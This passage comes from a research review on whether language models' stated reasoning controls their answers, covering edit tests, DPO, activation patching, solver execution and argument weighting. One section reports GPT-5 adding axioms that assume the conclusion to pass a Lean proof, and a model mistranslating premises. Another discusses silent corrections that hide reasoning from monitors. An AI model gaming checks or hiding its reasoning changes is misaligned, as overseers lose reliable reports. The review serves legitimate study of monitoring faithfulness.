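A tool's decision can only be as good as the structure it receives. A model that writes a faulty query may still give the right verdict after reading the table, but letting a tool decide removes that chance to recover. On AVeriTeC, just writing the checklist lowered scores. The eleven models tested both ways averaged 0.82 without a checklist and 0.61 when they wrote one first. People who want decisions they can steer may therefore have to accept worse ones, at least with models of this quality.

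### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone might edit the structure. When an edited checklist contradicts the student's answer, the model has to choose between them, and the prompt doesn't give the checklist priority. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. In the first, they warned the model that someone may have altered the structure and asked it to prefer the structure in a conflict. In the second, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even when it contradicts common sense.

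They describe the benefits as limited and inconsistent, which is fair overall. On RiceChem, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.27 to 0.17. On CRUXEval, it left Qwen3-235B's almost unchanged, at 0.14 compared with 0.15. But three of the larger models improved substantially on AVeriTeC: Qwen-3 14B rose from 0.46 to 0.65, Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76, and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. For these models, part of the apparent unfaithfulness seems to have been a reasonable response to conflicting information.

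By contrast, Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on AVeriTeC, while its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Guessing between two verdicts should be right about half the time. The model most likely stopped giving its verdict in a form the scoring program could read, so this result is probably weak evidence about faithfulness.

The third remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response y_w gives the decision that fits the edited structure, and the rejected response y_l keeps the decision that fits the original input. The training minimises the average of

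−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

where x is the prompt with the edited structure, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model can move from where it started.

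After training, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem, from 0.19 to 0.26 on TabFact and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on CRUXEval, but with a standard deviation of 14 points across three training runs. It gained only one to three points on three other datasets.

Fact-checking was an exception. Training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29. The trained model was usually right and its verdicts nearly always agreed with its checklists, but editing the checklist was no more effective than before. The checklist and the verdict presumably agreed because both reflected the same evidence.

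*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary et al., 2025) selects training examples by measuring how much the answer depends on each step. It replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from the same subject and records how far the log-probability of the answer drops. It then fine-tunes the model on rationales whose steps produced large drops. The paper reports better faithfulness for three models on three benchmarks, with accuracy comparable to that of a model trained for accuracy alone. The method needs no human annotations, but it selects for sensitivity to irrelevant replacements, and that sensitivity may not carry over to plausible edits.

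### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

A counterfactual edit makes the structure false. In one CRUXEval example, the function adds 1 to x and then doubles the result. With x = 3, the trace correctly records y = 4, and the researchers change it to 7. A model that follows the edit returns 14, although the code in the same prompt gives 8. F_Strong counts 14 as the right response, which is appropriate for measuring controllability, but a user who wanted correct answers would prefer 8.

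*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) allows a fair edit to introduce a false claim, but the edit should change only that claim and its direct implications, and introduce no other contradiction. Changing y to 7 alters only one value, but the new value necessarily conflicts with the code that computes y. Any test that edits a correct structure while keeping the input fixed risks this kind of conflict.

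Corrections make the structure true, but they may not avoid the problem. A model that misread the input will probably still misread it after the correction, so the true checklist may conflict with its reading as much as a false one would. The lower success rate of corrections therefore doesn't rule out distrust as an explanation.

A further complication with AVeriTeC is that its instructions tell the model to base the verdict on the checklist but do not state the rule for doing so, which leaves the model to infer it from examples. The tool receives only the yes and no answers, without the questions. If the claim is that a bridge never closed and a question asks whether it closed, "yes" counts against the claim, but a rule that uses only the answers cannot account for this. Unless every question is worded so that "yes" favors the claim, a model could depart from C because it understood the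 question.

A stronger form of distrust, in which a model realises that someone has tampered with its reasoning, seems less likely. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the rationales they gave to four open reasoning models. The models detected changes no better than chance without a warning, and only modestly better with one, even when the second half of the rationale had been deleted. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. However, these edits were mostly deletions, paraphrases and irrelevant insertions, and a model can disagree with a checklist that contradicts the text above it without suspecting tampering.

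### Editing the drafts of reasoning models

Somov and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen 3 models, and their format gave no model room to reason between the edited structure and the decision. A reasoning model that continues its own rationale after an edit can follow the change, explicitly reject it, or bypass it without mentioning it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested six open reasoning models this way, using graduate-level science questions and simpler factual ones.

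Xiong and colleagues' first experiment inserts a misleading step into the thinking. In one version, the step restates the options of a multiple-choice question with the labels shifted, so that the text of option A appears under B. A faithful model either follows the step without comment and moves its conclusion to the new label, or openly corrects the step and keeps its original conclusion. On the science questions, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 46% to 58%. QwQ-32B was faithful to the shifted labels 40% of the time when the step was worded as ordinary reasoning and 69% of the time when it was worded as a change of mind. The researchers suggest that wording the step as a change of mind prompts the model to re-evaluate, while it may pass over an ordinary step and continue as before.

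The second experiment changed the conclusion at the end of the thinking and checked whether the final answer agreed with it. QwQ-32B's answer agreed only 20% of the time on the science questions and 13% on the factual ones. Models often reasoned further in the visible response. Forcing an immediate answer usually increased agreement, for example from 23% to 77% for the smallest model on the science questions when the new conclusion was a bare assertion. An edit to the thinking can therefore lose its effect because the model goes on to reconsider the question.

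The models also responded differently when the new conclusion came with reasons. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted a bare assertion on 17% of the science questions and a conclusion with a plausible justification on 43%. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the bare assertion slightly more often than the justified conclusion. Larger models seem to weigh the support for an edit. This is good for accuracy, but it means that a person can't rely on overwriting a conclusion to change the answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the draft can be correct, but say they care more about consistent behavior because monitoring depends on it.

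*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 7,186 problems across seven tasks, including maths, code, law and paper review. Each test places a flawed argument at the start of the model's thinking and lets the model continue from there. For example, one argument miscounts the diagonals of an octagon as 16 by using the formula n(n − 4)/2. If the model accepts this and answers 16, it is wrong but faithful. It is also faithful if it says that the formula should be n(n − 3)/2 and answers 20. It is unfaithful if it continues towards 16 and then answers 20 without explaining the change, which the paper calls a silent correction.

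A response passes if its reasoning and answer are consistent both with and without the flawed argument, and if that argument has some causal influence. Consistency requires each part of the output to take the same position as the previous part or identify what was wrong with that part. The paper's examples count open self-correction as faithful. It is unclear how this fits the published formula for causal influence, which requires the reasoning or answer to reach a different position from the unedited run, because a model that corrects the flaw usually returns to its original position.

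Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. They were lowest on code (24%) and maths (28%), and highest on legal questions (70%). The failures were mostly inconsistencies after the insertion. Without the insertion, Qwen3-32B's outputs were consistent 99% of the time, so a model's ordinary rationales can look coherent even if its outputs become inconsistent after an edit.

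A reasoning model that openly rejects a false edit can pass the thinking-draft tests, but a model that rejects a false checklist fails F_Strong whatever its reasons. F_Strong's stricter standard makes sense for measuring controllability, because the edit has not had its intended effect. An open objection is still far better than a silent one for someone monitoring the model, because the rationale shows why the answer stayed the same.

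The tests are also difficult to run on proprietary models, because outside researchers generally cannot write the start of the model's thinking. Han, Lee and Do instead put the flawed argument in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. On maths, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. Han, Lee and Do attribute GPT-5.1's score largely to the model treating the argument as someone else's work and criticising it. Criticising a flawed argument is sensible, so the 74-point difference should not be read as a difference in faithfulness.

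### Removing steps and replacing activations

Another test deletes steps instead of changing them. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence at a time from a rationale and ask the model for the answer again. Necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, varied widely across 16 models. On grade-school maths, it was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, necessity was 0.1%.

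A model can score low on necessity even if it used its rationale. The test shows the model the original question again, so it can fill in whatever is missing. Several steps may also support the same answer. If a rationale mentions both that the reviewer found the film slow and that the reviewer found it dull, either point supports a negative verdict, and removing one changes nothing. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain GPT-5.4's score, because it would take at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning to bring necessity down to 0.1%, but two are enough if each supports the answer on its own.

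A high necessity score can also be misleading. Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity score of 73% on medical questions but answered only 26% of them correctly. Its answers may have changed so often because they were unstable, and the necessity score alone cannot distinguish this from careful reasoning in which every step affects the answer.

Asking for better explanations made little difference. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2, on 100 film reviews, to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. This is one model on an easy task, but it suggests that if schema designers add a field called "why this step matters", the model may fill it in convincingly without depending noticeably more on the step.

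The tests also give conflicting impressions of reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest necessity in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and versions of DeepSeek-R1. In *RFEval*, adding reinforcement learning with checkable rewards after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Xiong and colleagues found that a model agreed with edited conclusions less often after further reinforcement learning. These results can all be true, because such a model may need its steps to solve a problem and still readily correct a false one, often without stating the correction. The comparison in *RFEval* is better controlled because it uses versions of the same model, whereas Basu and Chakraborty compare models that differ in many other ways.

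All these methods change text that the model then reads. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this with changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, with facts of the form "The r of X is Y". For each step, they altered the problem so that the step gave a different name, ran the model on it, and saved the activations at the tokens where the model wrote that name. They then put those activations into the original run, without changing the written text, and checked whether the final answer became the one implied by the different name.

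For Qwen3-4B, this activation patching produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for editing the text. The difference was largest on the shortest problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far an answer depends on a step, and that results from such edits should be treated as upper bounds. Patching probably understates this dependence somewhat, though. Even patching the fact in the prompt that the step came from changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases.

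The text edits succeeded much more often than the edits to code traces, although both contradicted information in the prompt. In the lookup experiment, the model usually continued from the new name. It still had to look up the next fact and write the remaining steps, whereas the models tested on CRUXEval had the whole function in the prompt and only the answer left to write. Both Qwen models in the lookup experiment were small, but the comparison suggests that an edit can work despite contradicting the prompt when the model needs the edited step to continue.

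## Executing the rationale to obtain the answer

In *Breaking the Chain*, decisions followed edited structures most reliably when an external tool computed the decisions. Some formats use such a tool by design. The model writes a program or a graph, and an executor computes the answer from it, so other factors can affect the answer only through what the model wrote.

### Translating a problem for a solver

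Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the work into two stages. A language model translates the question into a symbolic program, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer. For Maya's pens, the program could be:

```
boxes = 3
pens_per_box = 12
given_away = 8
answer = boxes * pens_per_box - given_away
```

Program of Thoughts and program-aided language models, two methods from 2022 and 2023, likewise have the model write code for a computer to run.

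In symbols, the two stages are

z ~ M(· | x)  and  y = S(z)

where M is the language model, x the question, z the program and S the solver. Unlike in ordinary chain-of-thought, the question plays no part in the second stage. The program is therefore faithful, in that it really did produce the answer, even if it is the wrong program for the question.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same idea to logic problems, states the guarantee more cautiously. Its reasoning is faithful provided that the model formulates the problem correctly. That condition concerns a separate property, whether the program fits the question, and the solver has no way of checking it. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) has an example with invented words, which in shortened notation includes these two lines:

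```
dumpus(Stella)               Stella is a dumpus.
dumpus(x)  ->  not red(x)    Every dumpus is not red.
```

A solver concludes from these lines that Stella is not red. If the model had left out "not" in the second line, the solver would have concluded just as reliably that Stella is red.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) calls the two stages planning and execution. A solver makes execution dependable but leaves planning as opaque as before. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the resulting weaknesses: small translation errors can change the result completely, and a translation can lose information that the problem needs. One remedy is to translate the problem several times and take the majority answer, which helps only if the translations do not share a mistake. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) instead relaxes the logic when translation errors, or the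 problem itself, leave the solver without a unique answer. The method can then tolerate these cases, but its answer no longer follows strictly from everything the model wrote.

### Valid proofs from the wrong premises

A model that can guess the answer while translating a problem could choose a translation that produces that answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in one of the two datasets, uncertain. The model translates the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then writes a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

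When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, there was little sign of cheating. Between 87% and 99% of their outputs passed Lean's check. When they could choose their answer freely, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. When told to prove something that did not follow, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even if the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

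Splitting the work into two calls caused more trouble. The first call fixed the axioms, and the second was supposed to prove the theorem from them. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms during the second call. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the added axioms assumed the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to prove the theorem from the original ones, and a program could detect the additions by comparing the axioms from the two calls.

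DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises, which is harder to detect. In one problem from the single-call runs, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max". The model translated this as a design that Max adores and answered "true", although its reasoning had reached "uncertain" and the correct answer was "false". The language model that judged the translations did not detect the change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other mistranslations, so the low rate of cheating is a lower bound.

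### A graph worked by hand

The most detailed recent test of execution comes from Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Oleg Somov, who led *Breaking the Chain*, is one of them. Their models write a computational graph as a list of nodes in JSON. A constant node holds a number from the problem. An operation node names one of six operations (add, subtract, multiply, divide, power and remainder) and the earlier nodes it takes as inputs. Maya's pens become:

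```
[{"id": "boxes",        "type": "const", "value": 3},
 {"id": "pens_per_box", "type": "const", "value": 12},
 {"id": "given_away",   "type": "const", "value": 8},
 {"id": "total_pens",   "type": "op", "op": "mul",
                        "inputs": ["boxes", "pens_per_box"]},
 {"id": "pens_left",    "type": "op", "op": "sub",
                        "inputs": ["total_pens", "given_away"]}]
```

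The executor processes each node after the nodes it depends on. It multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, subtracts 8 to get 28, and returns the value of the last node. Operation nodes have no value field, so the model writes neither 36 nor 28. A short program would do the same calculation, but the graph makes each step a separate item with listed inputs, which is easy to score during training.

For the maths datasets, GPT-4o wrote the reference graphs, and the researchers executed each one to compare its result with the known answer. They also required the last node to be an operation, because otherwise a graph could just state the answer as a constant. They then fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on these graphs and continued with GRPO, sampling 16 graphs per problem. On maths problems, the reward has three parts:

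- Style: 2 points for a well-formed graph and −2 for any other output.
- Correctness: 3 points if executing the graph gives the right answer, 1 if the result is within 10% of it and 0.5 if it is within 20%. A worse result scores −0.5, a graph that cannot run −1.5, and an output without a valid graph −2.
- Overlap: 1 point for each constant and each computed value that also appears in the reference graph.

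Here are the scores for the correct graph and for two faulty ones:

| Graph | Style | Correctness | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 8 = 28 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 + 8 = 44 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 28 + 0 = 28 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, the model has worked out 28 itself and written it as a constant. The answer follows from the graph, and changing the 28 would change the answer, but the graph does not explain how many pens Maya bought. Execution alone cannot prevent such shortcuts. The overlap reward discourages them by giving points for the intermediate values.

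The overlap reward barely affected accuracy. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 44.0% on a set of altered grade-school problems, compared with 43.9% for the full method. Removing the correctness reward lowered the score only to 42.8%, probably because the overlap reward still gives a point for the right final value. Taking the majority answer from 16 graphs helped more than any change to the rewards, raising accuracy to 47.0%.

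### Results on five datasets

Three of the five datasets consist of maths problems. GSM8k+ contains grade-school problems in which the researchers have redefined the arithmetic operations, iGSM contains computer-generated problems with many irrelevant quantities, and MATH contains competition problems. In the other two, Entailment and ProofWriter, the model has to build a proof from a list of facts, and an output counts as correct only if it matches the reference proof. The table gives average scores for the four models, from 0 to 1:

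| Dataset | Free-form, fine-tuning | Graph, fine-tuning | Free-form, GRPO | Graph, fine-tuning and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| iGSM | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| MATH | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Entailment | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The complete graph method has the best average on every dataset except MATH, where it falls far behind. But its lead over free-form GRPO is hard to interpret. The free-form models were apparently not fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and their rewards covered only the answer and the format. This training did little to teach them to reproduce the reference proofs, so their near-zero scores on the last two datasets are weak evidence of how well they reason.

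The two fine-tuning columns are a fairer comparison of the formats. Graphs did better on GSM8k+ and Entailment, the same on ProofWriter, slightly worse on iGSM and much worse on MATH. Reinforcement learning then improved the graph models on all five datasets.

Much of the result on GSM8k+ is due to the executor. Each problem in this set keeps its original wording but has its own definitions of the four operations, which appear in the prompt. Suppose that for Maya's pens, a × b means 2a + b, and a − b means the usual difference plus 5. The multiplication then gives 18, and the subtraction gives the new correct answer, 15. The graph stays the same. A graph model doesn't need to use the new definitions, because the executor applies them, while a free-form model has to apply them in its written rationale. This is a benefit of execution, but it is not evidence that writing graphs improves a model's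 reasoning.

Graphs also used fewer tokens than free-form GRPO. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B averaged 233 tokens with graphs and 1,423 with free-form GRPO. When fine-tuned on short free-form solutions, the model used only 112 tokens and was almost as accurate (0.65 compared with 0.66).

### Why graphs do badly on competition maths

Senatorov and colleagues partly attribute the loss on MATH to contamination, meaning that the models saw the test problems during their original training. Free-form text would let the models reproduce remembered solutions, while the unfamiliar graph format would not. To measure contamination, the researchers placed another problem from the same dataset before each test problem and checked whether the test problem's text became more or less predictable to the model. An extra example usually makes new text more predictable, but it can disrupt the recall of memorized text. The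 contamination score is the share of problems that became less predictable. It was about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates MATH.

| Model | Contamination score | Free-form GRPO | Graph method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 70.8% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

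All four models had probably seen some of the problems before. If memory explained the loss, though, Falcon should have lost the most accuracy, but Qwen did. In relative terms, each model lost between 65% and 73% of its free-form accuracy, with no clear connection to its contamination score. However, models fine-tuned to answer without reasoning averaged 0.26 on MATH, better than the graph method, which might mean that they remembered answers. Yet Falcon scored only 0.23 this way, and Qwen scored 0.43.

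A simpler explanation is that many competition problems do not fit the format. If a problem asks how many prime numbers are below 50, none of the six operations can count them, so the model has to count them itself and write 15 as a constant. Other problems require solving for an unknown or considering several cases, and the model has to do this without free text before it can write the right formula. The errors of the three larger models are consistent with this explanation, since at least 71% of their failures on MATH came from incorrect operations or formulas and very few from invalid graphs. More than half of Gemma's failures were invalid graphs, so its loss has a different cause.

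Having the models write their reasoning in free text before the graph would test this explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with other output formats, reasoning first usually restored lost accuracy. Senatorov and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only problems that people can naturally express as graphs.

### When the model also states an answer

If an executor computes the answer, the answer always follows the graph. To find out whether the model itself relies on its graph, Senatorov and colleagues trained further versions that write the graph and then state an answer. Their training added two rewards, 3 points for a correct stated answer and 3 points for a stated answer that equals the result of executing the graph, whether or not that result is right.

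The second reward trains the models to do almost exactly what the tests measure, so better scores after reinforcement learning mainly show that the training worked. They are not evidence that writing graphs is enough to make a model faithful.

The first test compares the accuracy of the executed graphs with that of the stated answers. The second edits the graph, for instance by replacing an operation, and has the model answer again. It reports F_Strong, the share of problems on which the stated answer fits both the model's own graph and the edited one. Entailment has no separate answer to compare, so it is not in the table:

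| Measure | Training | GSM8k+ | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, in points | Examples in the prompt only | 12.1 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 28.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| | Fine-tuning and GRPO | 31.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| F_Strong, in percent | Examples in the prompt only | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 28.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.4 | 49.4 |
| | Fine-tuning and GRPO | 0.0 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 52.4 |

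The graph and the stated answer can have similar accuracy and still disagree often, because they may be right on different problems. After GRPO, the accuracies of Qwen3-4B's graphs and stated answers on MATH differed by less than half a percentage point, but the stated answer matched the graph only 69.0% of the time.

F_Strong improved on every dataset except GSM8k+, and Senatorov and colleagues conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning. The detailed scores support this conclusion less well. On MATH, GRPO raised the share of Llama 3.2 3B's answers that fitted its own graph from 35.2% to 87.5%, but the share that fitted the edited graph rose only from 44.9% to 47.1%. On iGSM, the first share rose from 77.2% to 97.7%, while the second fell slightly, from 67.5% to 65.7%. This model therefore improved mostly at giving answers that fit its own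 graphs, which the reward directly trained it to do.

The three reported scores also cannot all be percentages of the same set of problems. If 97.7% of answers fit the model's own graph and 65.7% fit the edited one, at least 63.4% must fit both, but the reported F_Strong is 50.3%.

For GSM8k+, Senatorov and colleagues changed the definitions of the operations in existing problems. After GRPO, executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer under the new definitions 44.29% of the time, but the model's stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time. The stated answers matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was repeating memorized answers.

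However, the model could also have worked out those answers from its graph. In the altered version of Maya's problem, the executor returns 15 and the model writes 28. The model may remember 28, or it may have used ordinary arithmetic to multiply 3 by 12 and subtract 8. Ordinary arithmetic on a correct graph gives the original answer, so a model that did this with graphs that were right 44.29% of the time would match the original answers about 44% of the time, which is very close to the actual figure. If the model were relying on memory, there would be no particular reason for the two figures to be similar.

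The results before training are also evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. With only examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's stated answers were right under the new definitions 21.22% of the time. This fell to 0.51% after fine-tuning, although any memory of the original problems already existed before it. The untrained model wrote much longer outputs in the accuracy experiments, averaging 880 tokens compared with 478 after GRPO, and may have used the extra text to apply the new definitions step by step. A trained model has to apply them without writing any intermediate values.

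Problems on which the graph is wrong could show whether the model answers from memory or calculates from its graph. If it relies on memory, it would still give the original answer, and if it calculates, it would give the answer the faulty graph implies. Either way, Qwen3-4B's stated answer would nearly always mislead someone who read its graph and then trusted that answer on these problems, so the executor's result is the one to use.

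### Executing theorems

Anantharangachar (2026), in *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, tries to extend execution to subjects such as abstract algebra. The system first assigns a problem to a family of theorems, such as group theory. It then selects an ontology, which lists the kinds of objects, states and operators in that field. The nodes of its graph are states, meaning sets of established facts, and the links are operators that lead from one state to the next:

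new state = (old state − facts removed) ∪ facts added

Each operator also has preconditions. For example, an operator that divides the size of a group by the size of one of its subgroups could run only if the state already included both sizes. Given a group of 12 elements and a subgroup of 3, it would add the fact that the ratio is 4.

This design would let people see which facts each step used, but the experiments don't establish that it solves problems. Anantharangachar reports how often the system completes each stage, but not how often its answers are correct. The system assigned a theorem family to 99.9% of problems and selected an operator for 77.5%, but made at least one valid move between states on only 42.4%. It was still counted as reaching its goal on 100% of problems, including the more than half on which it made no valid move.

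The figures are also inconsistent. The full system's goal rate is 86.6% instead of 100% in the experiment that removes parts of the system one at a time. The share of graphs that give the same result when rerun is 100% in that experiment and 42.4% in the main results. Removing the state layer or the checks on each state changed none of the reported measures, although both are supposed to be central to the method. At most, the paper shows that software can assemble graphs of this kind.

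### Weighing arguments instead of doing sums

Many claims cannot be settled by a formula. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2024) makes judgements about such claims executable. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes the claim's strength from the weighted arguments.

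The formula first combines all the weights on each side. For attacking arguments with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and supporting arguments with weights s₁, s₂ and so on, it computes

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…  and  S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

Two attacks of weight 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75. If there are no arguments on one side, its total is 0. The claim also has a starting score v, and its final strength is

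v − v(A − S) if the attacks are at least as strong, and
v + (1 − v)(S − A) if the support is stronger.

The system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. If an argument has its own supporters and attackers, the same formula first adjusts its weight.

One of the claims is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral, an open model, gave a weight of 0.85 to the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to the attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.71, but the verdict is "true" with either strength.

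A user who disagrees with an argument can change its weight. In another of the paper's examples, Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a weight of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its weight to 0.5 corrected the verdict to "true". For example, if the supporting argument has a weight of 0.7 and the starting score is 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 before the change and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 afterwards.

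Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the weight of an argument in favour cannot lower the claim's strength, and that raising the weight of one against cannot increase it. The edits to checklists and code traces in *Breaking the Chain* had no such guarantee. But an edit can still have no effect. If one supporting argument already has a weight of 1, for example, the combined support is 1 whatever the weights of the others. An edit can also change the strength without moving it across 0.5.

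The researchers tested the method on general claims designed to catch common misconceptions, claims that require several facts, and medical claims. Half the claims in each set are true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent for seven models, using one argument on each side:

| Method | Misconceptions | Several facts | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 |
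| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Arguments, neutral starting score | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| Arguments, starting score from the model | 74 | 66 | 58 |

Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to chain-of-thought's. This is roughly true when the model chooses the starting score, although accuracy is still four points lower on medical claims. Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference when the model chose the score. GPT-4o, which they tested only on medical claims, scored 85% with chain-of-thought, 83% with arguments and its own starting score, and 74% with arguments and a neutral starting score.

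In the neutral version, the written arguments and their weights fully determine the verdict, but this version is clearly less accurate. The other version gets much of its accuracy from the model's confidence in the claim, a single number with no argument supporting it. This starting score can override the arguments. If it is 0.9 and the attack is stronger than the support by 0.4, the final strength is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54, and the claim still counts as true. A user can see and change both the starting score and the weights, but cannot tell from the arguments where they came from.

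## Limiting what each reasoning step can see

With an executor, the question can affect the answer only through the program, but an executor can only run formal code. For language models that reason in ordinary text, other methods impose a similar restriction by withholding information from some steps, so that those steps cannot use it as a shortcut. For example, a model that must draw a conclusion from two facts without seeing the question cannot work backwards from the answer it expects.

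### Selecting facts and drawing conclusions

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each reasoning step into two language model calls. Each question comes with a context, a list of statements that includes everything needed for the answer and may also include irrelevant ones. The selection call receives the question and the context and picks a few statements. The inference call receives only those statements and writes something that follows from them. A program adds the new statement to the context, and the process repeats. For a question about Emily's fears, the inference call might receive "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice" and write that Emily is afraid of mice, without receiving the question.

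When the model could write its selections freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score every statement in the context and selected the one it scored as most probable. On ten logical reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters did almost twice as well this way as with chain-of-thought. However, the process ran for a fixed number of steps, whether or not it had reached an answer.

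Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned separate models for selection and inference, and added a third, the halter, which decides when to stop. Their selection model writes labels such as "sent 3", and a program replaces each label with the statement it refers to. They define a step as a pair (s, i), where s is the set of selected statements and i is the inference. A trace consists of a context C and a sequence of steps, and it can have two properties:

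- It is connected if every statement in each selection sₖ is either in C or is the inference iⱼ of an earlier step.
- It is valid if it is connected and each inference iₖ follows logically from its selection sₖ.

One of their questions asks which of four measures would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. In shortened form, the trace is:

```
context   1. A runway is a pathway for airplanes.
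          2. Airports have runways.
          3. More pathways usually mean less congestion.

step 1    1 and 2  ->  4. An airport runway is a pathway for airplanes.
step 2    4 and 3  ->  5. More airport runways usually mean less congestion.
```

After each step, the halter receives the question and the latest inference and checks whether they are enough to answer it. Statement 4 is not enough, but statement 5 is. The halter then receives statement 5 and the four options, without the question, and picks the closest match, which is to build more runways. If the process reaches a set limit without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

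The trace would no longer be connected if step 2 relied on a claim that the airport had only one runway, because that claim is not in the context. Selecting by label prevents this. If step 1 concluded that airports should build more runways, the trace would still be connected but not valid, and the design does not prevent that.

### Accuracy, invented facts and use of the trace

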